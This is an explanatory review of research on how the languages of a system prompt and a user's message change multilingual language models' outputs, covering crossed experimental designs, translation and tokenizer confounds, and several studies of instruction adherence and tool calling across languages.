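# How the language of the system prompt and of the user's message changes what multilingual language models say

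## Where language enters a prompt and what an experiment can vary

A multilingual language model learns from text in many languages and writes text in reply to text. Most people know such models as chat assistants, where the person asking usually writes only part of what the model receives. The company that runs the assistant supplies standing instructions before the conversation starts (the system prompt), and the customer then adds a user message. The two can be in different languages, as when a shop's developers write the system prompt in English and a customer complains in Polish. An instruction may also set the reply language to a third language, such as German.

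Researchers have asked whether these choices change more than the language of an answer. A model might also give different advice, endorse different values, or even sort colours differently. Their experiments are easier to understand once we know what text the model receives.

### One sequence of text

A chat model receives the whole conversation as a single sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a programmers' guide from a company that hosts open models, describes how software builds it. The software first stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role (system, user or assistant) and some content. A template joins the messages into one string with markers between them, and a tokenizer splits the string into tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model handles as units. In the guide's example, the system message instructs the model to be a friendly chatbot that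 always talks like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The string contains, in order, a marker for the system part, the pirate instruction, a marker for the user part, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there, explaining in pirate talk that helicopters are not food. Without the last marker, it may continue the user's question instead.

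Models differ in their markers and in how they divide the prompt into parts. According to XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, for instance, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models have a system part for technical settings and built-in tools, and a separate developer part. But every model of this kind receives the instructions and the question in the same string, so each token of the answer can depend on both a Spanish system prompt and an English question.

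Language can vary in at least six places.

| Place | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions | English rules for a Polish shop's assistant |
| User message | What the user writes | A complaint in Polish |
| Quoted material | Documents or search results inside the prompt | A German contract |
| Tool descriptions | Text explaining which outside programs the model can call | English names and explanations |
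| Requested reply language | An instruction to answer in a given language | "Answer in German", written in English |
| Persona instruction | A sentence telling the model who to be | "You are a native speaker of Dutch", written in English or in Dutch |

A persona instruction can name one language and be written in another, and so can a request for a reply in a particular language. A researcher who replaces a plain English prompt with a Dutch one that includes a Dutch persona therefore changes several things at once. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) separated these factors in *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* by assembling system prompts from 10,000 components in ten categories, with roles in one category and instructions about which language to use in another.

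Models that reason at length before answering add a seventh place where language enters, the written-out reasoning. This reasoning is not always in the assigned language. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models*, plan to analyse each run under its assigned language anyway and to report failures to use that language as a separate result. Dropping those runs would leave a non-random sample, perhaps of the easier questions.

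### Main effects and interactions

Suppose a researcher asks a model for advice about a noisy neighbour and counts how often it recommends going next door to talk. The figures in this example are invented.

| | User message in English | User message in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| **System prompt in English** | 60% | 50% |
| **System prompt in Spanish** | 56% | 30% |

This is a crossed design, which tests every combination of the two factors. The main effect of the user message's language is the average change from switching that message to Spanish. The change is 50 − 60 = −10 points under the English system prompt and 30 − 56 = −26 points under the Spanish one, so the main effect is −18 points. Switching the system prompt to Spanish changes the result by 56 − 60 = −4 points when the user message is in English and 30 − 50 = −20 points when it is in Spanish, so the system prompt's main effect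 is −12 points.

The interaction is the extent to which one factor's effect depends on the setting of the other. Here it is −26 − (−10) = −16 points: switching the user message to Spanish lowers the figure by 16 points more when the system prompt is already Spanish. Starting from the system prompt gives the same number, −20 − (−4) = −16. (Some papers halve it.)

Many studies use only same-language prompts, comparing, for example, all-English prompts with all-Spanish ones. In this example they would find a drop from 60% to 30%. Those 30 points are the sum of the two main effects, and the two cells don't show how much each contributes. A model affected only by the language of the system prompt could produce the same two figures, as could one affected only by the language of the user's message. Translating only the system prompt can also mislead, because the score drops by 4 or 20 points depending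 on the language in which the user writes.

An interaction can also exist without main effects. If accuracy were 70% in both same-language cells and 60% in both bilingual cells, each main effect would be zero and the interaction would be 20 points. A model that does better whenever the languages match would produce this pattern, and Zhang and colleagues found a slight advantage for system prompts in the question's language.

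The number of runs in a crossed design grows quickly. For each of seven languages, Zhu and Wang test every combination of question and reasoning in that language or English. All seven languages share the all-English condition, so there are 7 × 3 + 1 = 22 conditions. With 240 problems, three models and three limits on reasoning length, that makes 47,520 runs. So far they have published the plan but no results.

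### Confounds that recur

Crossing separates the factors that a researcher varies on purpose. It does nothing about confounds, the other things that change along with them.

Translation can change a question's meaning. English "should" can become Spanish *debería* (ought to) or the stronger *debe* (must), and a model that answers the two differently may be reacting to the strength of the wording. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) found that translation errors were associated with measurably lower accuracy, even after controlling for faults in the English original and for whether the model could answer that original. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) cites an item-by-item analysis of a Spanish version of MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, which traced a significant share of the models' errors to ambiguous answer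 options, mistranslated terms and lost cues of tone or context. Mistranslations are probably harder to notice in questions about values, because those questions have no answer key.

The number of tokens in a prompt also depends on its language. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, ran the same news texts through seven current tokenizers and divided each count by the English one. Spanish needed 1.23 to 1.46 times as many tokens as English, simplified Chinese 0.95 to 1.40 times, and Hindi from 1.34 times with Google's Gemma 3 to 4.56 times with Alibaba's Qwen3. French needed 1.31 to 1.58 times as many, partly because the French texts contain 1.18 times as many characters and partly because each character takes 1.11 to 1.33 times as many tokens. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" becomes four tokens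 in Gemma 2 and nine in Qwen3. An unfamiliar script is only part of the reason for high ratios. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, found a ratio of 2.37 for Yoruba, which uses Latin letters with tone marks and underdots, and 1.56 for Bengali, which uses a non-Latin script.

A cap on reply length set in tokens cuts off a Hindi answer sooner than an English one with the same content. A score based on the probability of the first token may compare a whole English word with a fragment of a Ukrainian one. The tokenizer also affects how well a model learns a language. In *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026) trained 54 small models that differed only in their tokenizer. In all 31 languages, the quality of text prediction varied more between tokenizers than between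 runs with different random seeds. Still, researchers cannot simply correct for token counts. Roy and colleagues warn that the counts do not measure the quality of answers, and a model can work well in a language that its tokenizer splits into many short pieces.

Language also affects scoring. A program that accepts only one exact word will mark a right answer wrong if it is in another language or notation. For example, "1.500" means fifteen hundred in much of the Spanish-speaking world and one and a half in English. Ovcharov told models to sort Ukrainian texts by topic and reply with the English name of the category, and needed a list of Ukrainian equivalents to score models that replied in Ukrainian. Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, converted local number formats before marking maths answers. Without such adjustments, researchers can mistake a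 formatting habit for a difference in judgement.

Models are also better at some languages than others. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, gave four open models the same school maths problems in eleven languages. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest, solved 78.8% of them in English and 53.2% in Japanese, while Qwen3-32B solved 95.6% and 77.6%. If a model is weak in the language of a question about values, it may default to the middle option or the first one listed, and the result can be mistaken for a cultural difference. The size of these gaps is uncertain, because Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found several translation errors in the same set of problems and showed that the method of extracting answers also affected the scores.

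Finally, results vary from run to run. Chat systems usually draw each token at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Zhu and Wang will switch this sampling off and check that each model repeats its output exactly. Even then, results depend on which questions the researcher picked. With 204 test texts, Ovcharov had a margin of error of 5 to 7 points either way on each accuracy figure. In the invented neighbour example, 200 independent answers per cell would give each main effect a margin of about 7 points and the interaction one of about 13, so the interaction of −16 would be only slightly larger than its margin. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many answers, and even more if the 200 answers come from 20 questions asked ten times each.

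### Why language might matter at all

The main reason to expect an effect is the uneven mix of languages in the training text. English made up 43% of the documents that Takase and Honda sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and Russian, the next most common language, just under 10%. English appears to make up an even larger share of the text that models are trained on. Developers seldom publish the figures, so Takase and Honda had models write 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counted the languages. They estimate that English makes up 73% to 92% of the training text of Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The method is indirect, but it ranked the languages in nearly the right order for Llama 2, whose developers published a breakdown.

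Training text differs between languages in content as well as amount. Spanish web pages are mostly not translations of English ones, and they cover different laws, news and regional disputes. Takase and Honda found that scores on maths and general knowledge in Japanese rose with the total computation spent on training, whereas scores on questions about Japanese culture rose with the computation spent on Japanese text. Both relationships were loose. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers, which has a large effect on how politely and cautiously it responds. Dhaliwal and colleagues describe this later stage as "predominantly English-centric". Behaviour learned in English does carry over to other languages, but incompletely. A model given a Spanish prompt might therefore draw on different material and on behaviour it has been trained in less.

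Before 2025 the common advice was to prompt in English, because Shi and colleagues in 2022, and Huang, Etxaniz and their colleagues in 2023, had raised scores by having models translate questions into English or reason in it. *Is Translation All You Need?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same on standard tests with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, both long since superseded. But GPT-3.5 did better on real users' questions in Japanese, Chinese and Spanish when they were left untranslated.

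### Three claims to keep apart

A study may claim only that the output changes with the language of the prompt. The output does change in the invented table, and a researcher can say so after repeating the runs, checking the translations and scoring both languages fairly. Such a change need not be a fault. Zhang and colleagues treat identical answers across languages as desirable, but they note that some questions may naturally have different answers where cultural norms differ.

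To show that the output changes towards what speakers of that language say, the researcher also needs Spanish speakers' answers to the same question. If 70% of them would go next door and talk, the fall from 60% to 30% moves the model's answers further from theirs. The comparison depends on which Spanish speakers the researcher asks, since people in Madrid and Lima may deal with their neighbours quite differently.

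The hardest claim to support is that the model's answers change for the same reasons as people's. Someone who grew up speaking Spanish learned its words while hearing them and looking at things. A model trained on text could give the same answer because its training text describes how Spanish speakers behave, or because a persona instruction triggers a stereotype. We can't tell which of these happened just because the model's answers match people's. Better tests use invented words and other material that the training text cannot have covered, or measure what happens inside the model while it answers.

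## Experiments that translate only the system prompt

The simplest experiment translates the system prompt and leaves the user's messages unchanged. In *Imperative Interference*, Mason (2026) did this with the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Mason examined whether translation makes the model less obedient, and whether instructions that work well together in English interfere with each other in Spanish.

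An earlier analysis, *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026), split the prompt into 56 consecutive blocks. For the new study, Mason used Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 to translate the blocks into Mandarin, French and Spanish, with instructions to keep the commanding tone and leave tool names in English. Mason could remove 22 of the blocks without breaking the assistant's tools or its security rules, and for each of these wrote a probe, an English user message that tests whether a model follows that block's instruction. Some replies are checked for forbidden items such as emoji, some are scored on length, and some are graded by a model. Each probe ran three times at temperature 0, which turns off random sampling. The table gives the average adherence over the 22 probes, where 1 is full adherence.

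| Model | English | Mandarin | French | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.853 | 0.783 | 0.774 | 0.736 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.781 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.755 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.799 | 0.786 | 0.771 | 0.757 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.726 | 0.819 | 0.753 | 0.788 |

Three models did best with English instructions. Mistral, from a French company, did worst with English and best with Mandarin. Spanish instructions lowered Haiku's score by 0.117 and raised Mistral's by 0.062, so their effect depended on the model.

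Scores on single instructions changed much more than the averages did. The commit-restrictions block forbids the assistant to use its to-do-list tool, TodoWrite, while it is committing code (saving changes to the project's history). Haiku scored 1.00 on this block in English and 0.00 in Mandarin, while Gemini scored 0.00 in English and 1.00 in Mandarin. But later in the same paper, Gemini scores 0.00 on the block in every language, with both the original and the rewritten wordings. Either one of Gemini's Mandarin figures is a mistake or the result did not repeat.

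Other reversals were plainly caused by the translation. Claude Code has a helper agent called Explore, and one instruction tells the model to hand complex analysis to it. The Spanish version turned the name into the ordinary verb *explorar*, and Haiku's score fell from 1.00 to 0.22. That drop lowered Haiku's average by 0.78 ÷ 22 = 0.035, nearly a third of its total loss in Spanish. The Mandarin version added bold to the word for "prefer" in an instruction about searching, and Haiku's score rose from 0.50 to 1.00. Mason points out both changes and says that no native speaker checked the translations. Gemini was also a doubtful choice of translator. Mason wanted to keep Claude from translating its own instructions, but Gemini was then tested on its own translations.

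The scores are rough. Every result for a single instruction comes from one user message, and three runs at temperature 0 mostly repeat one another. The model under test also graded some of its own replies. The paper gives the number of self-graded probes as 7 of 22 in its methods and 18 of 22 in its table of costs. If the higher number is right, most of Haiku's score comes from its own grading. The paper also doesn't report which language the models replied in. A Spanish system prompt may well lead to some Spanish replies, which would be longer and lose points on the length probes.

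### Removing one instruction at a time

To find out how the instructions affect each other, Mason used ablation, which means removing a part to see what it contributed. Mason ran all the probes with the full prompt, ran them again with one block deleted and the other 55 kept, and subtracted the first average score from the second. Mason calls a block cooperative if the result is negative, meaning that the model obeyed less without the block, and competitive if the result is positive, meaning that it obeyed more.

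Take the block labelled no-time-estimates. Deleting it from the English prompt changed Haiku's adherence by −0.140, from about 0.85 to about 0.71. Deleting its translation from the Spanish prompt changed adherence by +0.078, from about 0.74 to about 0.81. The paper prints the results for five blocks, all with Haiku:

| Block removed | English | Spanish | French | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| objectivity | −0.054 | +0.102 | −0.032 | +0.015 |
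| no-time-estimates | −0.140 | +0.078 | −0.021 | −0.094 |
| no-new-files | −0.099 | +0.066 | +0.002 | +0.064 |
| todowrite-repeated | −0.090 | +0.057 | −0.045 | +0.009 |
| no-overengineering | −0.098 | +0.033 | −0.020 | +0.074 |

Deleting a block should lower the average somewhat, because a model that never receives an instruction will often break it. Failing one probe out of 22 can lower the average by at most 0.045. The English drops in the table are all larger than that, so deleting a block must also have changed how Haiku handled other instructions. All 22 removals lowered the average in English. In Spanish most of them raised it, in French most had weak effects, and in Mandarin some raised it and others lowered it.

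The 22 results with the same sign are weaker evidence of a contrast between English and Spanish than they seem, because each is a difference from the same full-prompt score. If the full English prompt happened to suit these probes well, almost any edit would lower the score, and all the signs would be negative. A Spanish prompt that happened to suit them poorly would push the signs the other way. Mason also reports that the effects of the blocks in English and Spanish are negatively correlated (r = −0.274), and that no pair of languages shows a positive correlation. The English-Spanish correlation is not significant by the usual test, which requires about 0.42 in either direction with 22 blocks. Effects that don't repeat from one measurement to the next would also fail to correlate across languages. Running the English ablation again with slightly reworded probes would show how much of the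 pattern is stable.

Mason then removed blocks in combinations. Trying every combination of 22 blocks would take more than four million prompts, so Mason used a covering array, a much smaller set of prompts in which every pair of blocks is missing together at least once. The mean pairwise effect was −0.116 in English and +0.010 in Spanish. The English figure supports the idea that the instructions reinforce one another. The Spanish figure seems too close to zero to call "competitive", and only 7 of the 22 probes counted as competitive. Mason did not test whether the difference between the two languages could be due to chance, and ran the ablations only on Haiku.

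### Padding the prompt and rewriting commands

The Mandarin translation has 6,910 characters against 15,970 in English, so Mason tested whether the shorter prompt was making the models behave alike by padding it with neutral filler until the character counts matched. If length were the cause, padding should have increased the variance between models, but the variance fell slightly, from 0.119 to 0.104. Scores on individual instructions moved in both directions. Padding raised Gemini's score from 0.0 to 1.0 on an instruction to communicate in plain text and lowered Haiku's from 1.0 to 0.28 on the instruction about the Explore agent.

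Character count is a poor measure of prompt length here. Serval's counts showed that Chinese text takes roughly as many tokens as its English equivalent, so the Mandarin prompt was probably about as long as the English one before padding, and the padding may have doubled its length. Nobody repeated the ablation with the English prompt padded to match the Spanish one, which is 20% longer in characters.

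Mason had noticed that instructions describing a conditional procedure ("When X, do Y not Z") varied 2.9 times as much across languages as instructions that state a rule directly. The commit-restrictions block is a procedure of this kind, so in the next experiment Mason rewrote it as a list of facts, with TodoWrite under "Disabled" and the staging of specific files under "Required", and changed nothing else. The variance of the block's score across the four languages, averaged over the four models, fell by 81%, from 0.157 to 0.029, mostly because Haiku's score in Mandarin rose from 0.00 to 1.00. A second rewrite, a compact list in brackets, lowered the variance by 38%, which was not statistically significant.

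The other 21 probes served as controls and hardly changed. Mason reports p = 0.029 for the 81% reduction, from a permutation test, which shuffles the results repeatedly and counts how often the shuffled data show a reduction at least as large. It is unclear what was shuffled. Ranking the rewritten instruction against the 21 controls can't give a p-value below 1/22, or about 0.045. The result covers one instruction, so it shows only that this rewrite helped with this block, but a developer could reasonably try the same kind of rewrite on a rule that fails in translation.

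In the last experiment, Mason returned to the Spanish prompt and pairwise ablation, again with Haiku, and rewrote by hand three blocks that had looked strongly competitive. For example, "Utiliza estas herramientas MUY frecuentemente" (use these tools VERY often) became "Frecuencia de uso: muy alta" (frequency of use: very high). The mean pairwise effect moved from +0.010 to −0.055, about half the size of the English figure, and the number of competitive probes fell from 7 to 4. The probe for the proactive-agents block went from +0.274 to −0.380. Three blocks that Mason had not touched also changed sign. The largest shift among them, from +0.123 to −0.267, was for no-compat-hacks, an instruction against clumsy code for backward compatibility. If the mean is taken over the 22 probes, the proactive-agents and no-compat-hacks probes account for nearly three quarters of the overall change.

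### Is the social force of commands the cause?

Mason's explanation is that commands carry different social weight in different languages. A long series of orders sounds like one consistent authority in English, but like several authorities making rival demands in Spanish, where Mason takes the imperative to be more personal and direct. On this account, models learn the convention from Spanish training text. "TodoWrite: disabled" is not an order, so it can't compete with one. Mason considers the change in the three untouched blocks the best evidence for this explanation, since fewer commands would reduce competition throughout the prompt.

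More ordinary explanations could account for the same results. Mason chose the three Spanish blocks because their effects were among the most extreme, and extreme measurements tend to be milder when repeated, even if nothing has changed. Measuring the original Spanish prompt again would have shown how much of the shift comes from this. One of the rewritten blocks also concerned the to-do list, as do two of the three untouched blocks, plan-with-todo and todowrite-repeated. A clearer statement about a tool could easily improve a model's handling of other instructions about that tool, whatever the grammatical mood.

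The rewrites also changed more than the grammatical mood. The new commit-restrictions block dropped the conditional structure and gave each item its own line and an explicit status. "Debes usar proactivamente" (you must use proactively) became a list beginning with the status "available", which seems to be a weaker instruction. A version that kept the list format but phrased each line as an order would isolate the effect of the commands.

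Mason's own classification is also evidence against the social account. Mason calls the instructions that varied little across languages "declarative", but the examples given, "Do X" and "Don't do X", are commands. The instructions that varied a lot are conditional procedures. The figure of 2.9 therefore suggests that translation changes the effect of conditional instructions a lot, but it doesn't measure any difference between commands and statements of fact.

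Contradictions in the English original are another possible explanation. In *Arbiter*, Mason had already found four conflicts in the prompt between an instruction to "ALWAYS use" TodoWrite and instructions never to use it when making commits or proposing code changes. Mason also found 13 cases of a rule repeated two or three times in slightly different words. Removing one of two conflicting instructions can improve obedience to the other. A small change in emphasis during translation could determine which instruction the model follows, even if social convention played no part.

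Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes similar clashes in real use, such as "DO NOT add comments" appearing in the same request as "leave documentation as appropriate". The company has since removed more than 80% of the Claude Code system prompt for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Those evaluations measure whether the code works rather than whether the model obeys each rule, so they don't contradict the finding that every English removal hurt Haiku. However, Mason's results come from a prompt that Anthropic's current models no longer receive.

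The more general idea that models respond to social cues has better support. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, contradictory instructions, such as a system prompt asking for at least ten sentences and a user message asking for fewer than five. The models followed such instructions 75% to 91% of the time when there was no conflict. When the instructions conflicted, the models obeyed the system prompt alone in 10% to 46% of cases on average. Presenting an instruction as coming from an authority or an expert, or as the majority view, influenced the models more than placing it in the system prompt. But Geng and colleagues did not compare prompt languages, and Mason offers no data on how Spanish speakers react to a page of commands. The claim that Spanish commands compete because of how Spanish speakers use them remains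 a guess, as does Mason's prediction that training a model on principles written as commands would make its behaviour depend on the language.

### Other tests of translated system prompts

Nobody appears to have repeated the ablation, with Claude Code's prompt or any other. Mason presents it as the first study to test a system prompt instruction by instruction in several languages, and describes Zhang and colleagues as treating the prompt as a single unit. That is a little unfair to Zhang and colleagues, who did relate types of component to the results. They found that prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, or that included an emotional appeal or a scenario, tended to go with more robust behaviour across languages, but they did not measure whether one instruction weakens another.

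The average scores are easier to check. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, tested 13 models in six languages, mainly to see what happens when instructions conflict. They also ran each task without a conflict. The system prompt then held an instruction such as a format rule, a request for a translation or a persona. These are the scores, in percent, when only the system prompt's language changed and the text in the user's position was in English:

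| Model | English | Spanish | French | German | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 98.1 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.1 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 93.5 | 92.0 | 95.8 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 94.5 | 93.2 | 90.1 | 93.8 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 82.3 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 84.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 80.5 | 67.7 | 64.3 | 60.3 | 60.1 |

Both studies tested Haiku 4.5. Moon and colleagues found that it lost 0.2 points in Spanish, while Mason found a loss of almost 12. Haiku lost more when the other text came from a tool instead of a user, scoring 95.5 with English instructions, 89.5 with French, 88.7 with Spanish and 86.8 with Chinese. Mistral's higher scores in other languages than in English did not reappear, though Moon and colleagues tested a smaller Mistral model. Qwen3-30B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, did best with Chinese instructions,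 and the small Llama model lost more than 20 points in Chinese and Hindi.

Two differences between the studies may explain why Haiku did so well. Moon and colleagues reviewed their machine translations by hand and corrected recurring errors, so a mistake like the one with Explore was less likely to remain. Their system prompts were also short, whereas Mason's had 56 blocks. If instructions interfere with each other in Spanish, a prompt with a single rule would not show it. Testing Haiku with one, ten and fifty carefully translated instructions would help separate the two explanations.

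The language of the instructions had almost no effect on a newer model doing a different task. *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate journalism between Spanish and Chinese, with instructions in English, Spanish or Chinese. The mean quality score was 8.33 with English or Spanish instructions and 8.20 with Chinese. Explaining the purpose of the translation in the prompt mattered considerably more than the prompt's language.

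## Experiments that vary the system prompt and the user's message separately

Experiments must vary the language of the system prompt and of the user's message separately to show which matters more, and whether models do better when the two match. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools*, by Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues at Saudi Arabia's social insurance agency (2026), reports the largest such experiment so far. It tests tool calling, in which a model reads descriptions of outside programs and writes a request to one of them, such as asking a weather service about a particular city.

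### English and Arabic in a tool-calling prompt

Kubrak and colleagues started with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a widely used English test. They translated its system prompts, user queries and tool definitions into Arabic, mostly by machine, and ran all eight combinations of English and Arabic across these three parts. The 14 types of task include picking the right tool from several, making several calls at once, and noticing that no available tool fits the request.

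They tested five open models. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 made their calls both through a built-in feature and as ordinary text, in 16 settings each. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and a third Qwen3 model used only the built-in feature, in 8 settings each. That makes 2 × 16 + 3 × 8 = 56 settings and 56 × 14 = 784 runs, each with an accuracy score.

Kubrak and colleagues paired runs that differed only in the language of the query, the tool definitions or the system prompt, which gave 392 pairs for each factor. The English query scored higher in 350 pairs and the Arabic one in 10, with 32 ties. English tool definitions scored higher in 322 pairs and Arabic ones in 37. The results for the system prompt were far more balanced, although English still had a statistically significant advantage (p ≈ 0.005). Half of the 32 query ties are not evidence about the effect of language, because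 they occurred when gpt-oss-20b scored zero on all four task types that require several calls at once.

Win counts show how consistent an effect is, but not how large it is. The count would be the same whether English queries had scored half a point or 40 points higher in each of those 350 pairs. The p-values don't show the size of the effect either. They come from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and checks whether the ranks favour one side more than expected by chance. With 392 pairs, even a very small average difference can be statistically significant. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, but the Arabic queries for each task type appear in 28 pairs, so one poor set of translations affects all 28. A result of 350 to 10 would still be significant after any reasonable correction for this, but the result with a p-value of 0.005 might not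 be.

The paper reports an average accuracy loss of 5% to 10% for Arabic queries, but on some tasks accuracy fell from 80–90% to 40–60%. Both figures can be right only if the difference was just a few points in many other comparisons. The paper doesn't give mean scores for each combination of languages. It also gives no average for the system prompt, so a developer can't tell whether an Arabic system prompt lowers accuracy by a tenth of a point or by three points.

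Kubrak and colleagues discuss one interaction, between the language of the query and that of the tool definitions. They call it a "compounding language penalty" because models did worst when both were in Arabic. But that combination would also be the worst if two separate losses just added up. The evidence for an interaction is a scatter plot in which the points with Arabic definitions tend to lie level with the others or lower. They don't estimate the size of the interaction.

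The paper also does not report the interaction between the system prompt's language and the query's language, which would show whether matching the two matters. Half of the 392 system-prompt pairs have English queries and half have Arabic ones. If an Arabic system prompt helped with Arabic queries but hurt with English ones by slightly more, the pooled comparison would look much as it does now. Analyzing the 196 pairs for each query language separately would settle this for these five models without any new runs.

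The scoring may also exaggerate the losses, because a program compares each call, including the values filled in, with an expected one. Suppose a user asks in Arabic about the weather in Riyadh and the model fills in the city's Arabic name. If the expected value is "Riyadh", the answer counts as wrong even though the model understood the request. Kubrak and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring may misjudge free-form Arabic values. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) suggests that the problem is hard to fix with instructions, since models still often filled in values in the wrong language when explicitly instructed to leave the user's words untranslated. A real weather service might also reject the Arabic name, so the error matters in practice even though it doesn't show that the model misunderstood Arabic.

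### Newer models in longer tasks

*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026), a later test of customer-service agents, found a much smaller effect of the user's language. Models acted as agents for a shop, an airline and a phone company. Each agent had to talk to a customer played by another model, follow the company's policies, look things up in a database and make changes with tools. The agents were GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2.5, and the test languages were Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino.

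| Translated parts | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 62% |
| Conversation | 61% |
| Tool descriptions | 55% |
| Conversation, tool descriptions, policies and database | 51% |

Translating the conversation lowered task completion by one point on average. Some of that drop may come from the model playing the customer, which also made more serious errors outside English. The figure for translated tool descriptions is harder to interpret because it covers only two of the three agents. In the all-English setting, Kimi-K2.5 completed 75% of tasks, GPT-5-mini 66% and Qwen3-235B 45%. Leaving out Kimi-K2.5 would by itself lower the English average to 55.5%, so the apparent loss from translated tools might have nothing to do with language.

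The drop to 51% covers all three agents, and its size varied by language. The agents completed 58% of the fully translated tasks in Chinese and 45% in Thai. The company policies serve as a system prompt here. Nguyen and colleagues translated them only together with everything else, so we can't tell how much of the 11-point drop came from the policies and how much from the tools, the data or the conversation.

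Several differences could explain why the user's language mattered so little here and so much in Riyadh. SEATauBench scores an agent mainly on the final state of the database. When the tools were in another language, its software also converted the values in each call back into English before running it. Even in the fully translated setting, faulty values were rare, at 0.9 per 100 turns, compared with about 6 each for skipped actions and broken guidelines. The models here are also larger and mostly newer. A one-point average loss could also be consistent with a lopsided count of wins, since hundreds of small losses would produce such a count.

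### System prompts in English or in the question's language

Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether it matters if the system prompt is in the same language as the question. They assembled 1,000 system prompts at random from their collection of components and tried each one with questions in English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. In one condition the system prompt was always in English, and in the other it was in the language of the question. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MATH500 (difficult mathematics) and UniMoral (moral judgements). They used three small open models, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

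They scored each system prompt on four measures:

- Mean accuracy is the share of correct answers, averaged over the five languages.
- Accuracy variance is the average squared distance between each language's accuracy and that mean. If a model scores 60%, 50%, 50%, 50% and 40%, the mean is 50% and the variance is (0.1² + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.1²) ÷ 5 = 0.004.
- Consistency is the share of questions that get the same answer in all five languages, whether or not the answer is right.
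- Length variance is the variance between languages in the average number of tokens per answer.

Zhang and colleagues use length variance to judge whether a model reasons similarly in each language. This is a weak measure, because the same reasoning takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

| Measure | English system prompt | System prompt in the question's language |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 50.33% | 50.97% |
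| Accuracy variance | 0.0108 | 0.0100 |
| Consistency | 26.53% | 26.76% |
| Length variance | 431,338 | 414,644 |

Matching the system prompt to the language of the question gave slightly better results on all four measures. Accuracy rose by 0.64 points. That average includes English questions, for which the two conditions are identical, so the gain for the other four languages was about 0.64 × 5 ÷ 4 = 0.8 points. The standard deviation of accuracy across languages was about 10 points in both conditions. Zhang and colleagues report statistical significance for the two variances but not for accuracy or consistency. They call the disadvantage of English prompts marginal and note that using a single English prompt saves the work of translation.

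The design also leaves out some combinations, such as French system prompts with Spanish questions and Hindi system prompts with English questions. Without those, it is hard to know whether the small gain came from matching the languages itself. A Spanish system prompt might help with a Spanish question only because it makes a Spanish answer more likely, in which case an English system prompt that asks for a Spanish answer could have the same effect.

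### The content of the system prompt

The choice of components mattered more than the choice of language. Zhang and colleagues used a regression to estimate how each kind of component relates to the scores when the others are held constant. The table shows the coefficients for mean accuracy. Praise ("you are smart and reliable"), safety reminders and attempts to override the model's restrictions were not significantly related to mean accuracy.

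| Component | Example | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | Break the question into smaller ones | +0.026 |
| Emotional appeal | This matters for my career | +0.021 |
| Scenario | The fate of the world depends on the answer | +0.012 |
| Role | Be a mathematician | −0.015 |
| Behaviour | Rephrase the question before answering | −0.021 |
| Style | Be humorous | −0.047 |
| Language use | Translate the question into several languages and combine the insights | −0.122 |

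Instructions about language did by far the most harm. Zhang and colleagues found in the outputs that switching between languages often distorted the meaning. But the category also includes plain requests to reply in the language of the question, and whether those were harmful too can't be determined from the single coefficient.

A program then searched for better system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, it altered a population of prompts and kept the most promising ones. Running every candidate on every question would have taken too much computation, so a small model, trained on the earlier results, predicted the four scores from the text of the prompt. Mean accuracy counted for half of the overall score, accuracy variance for a quarter, and the other two measures for an eighth each. All the candidates were in English.

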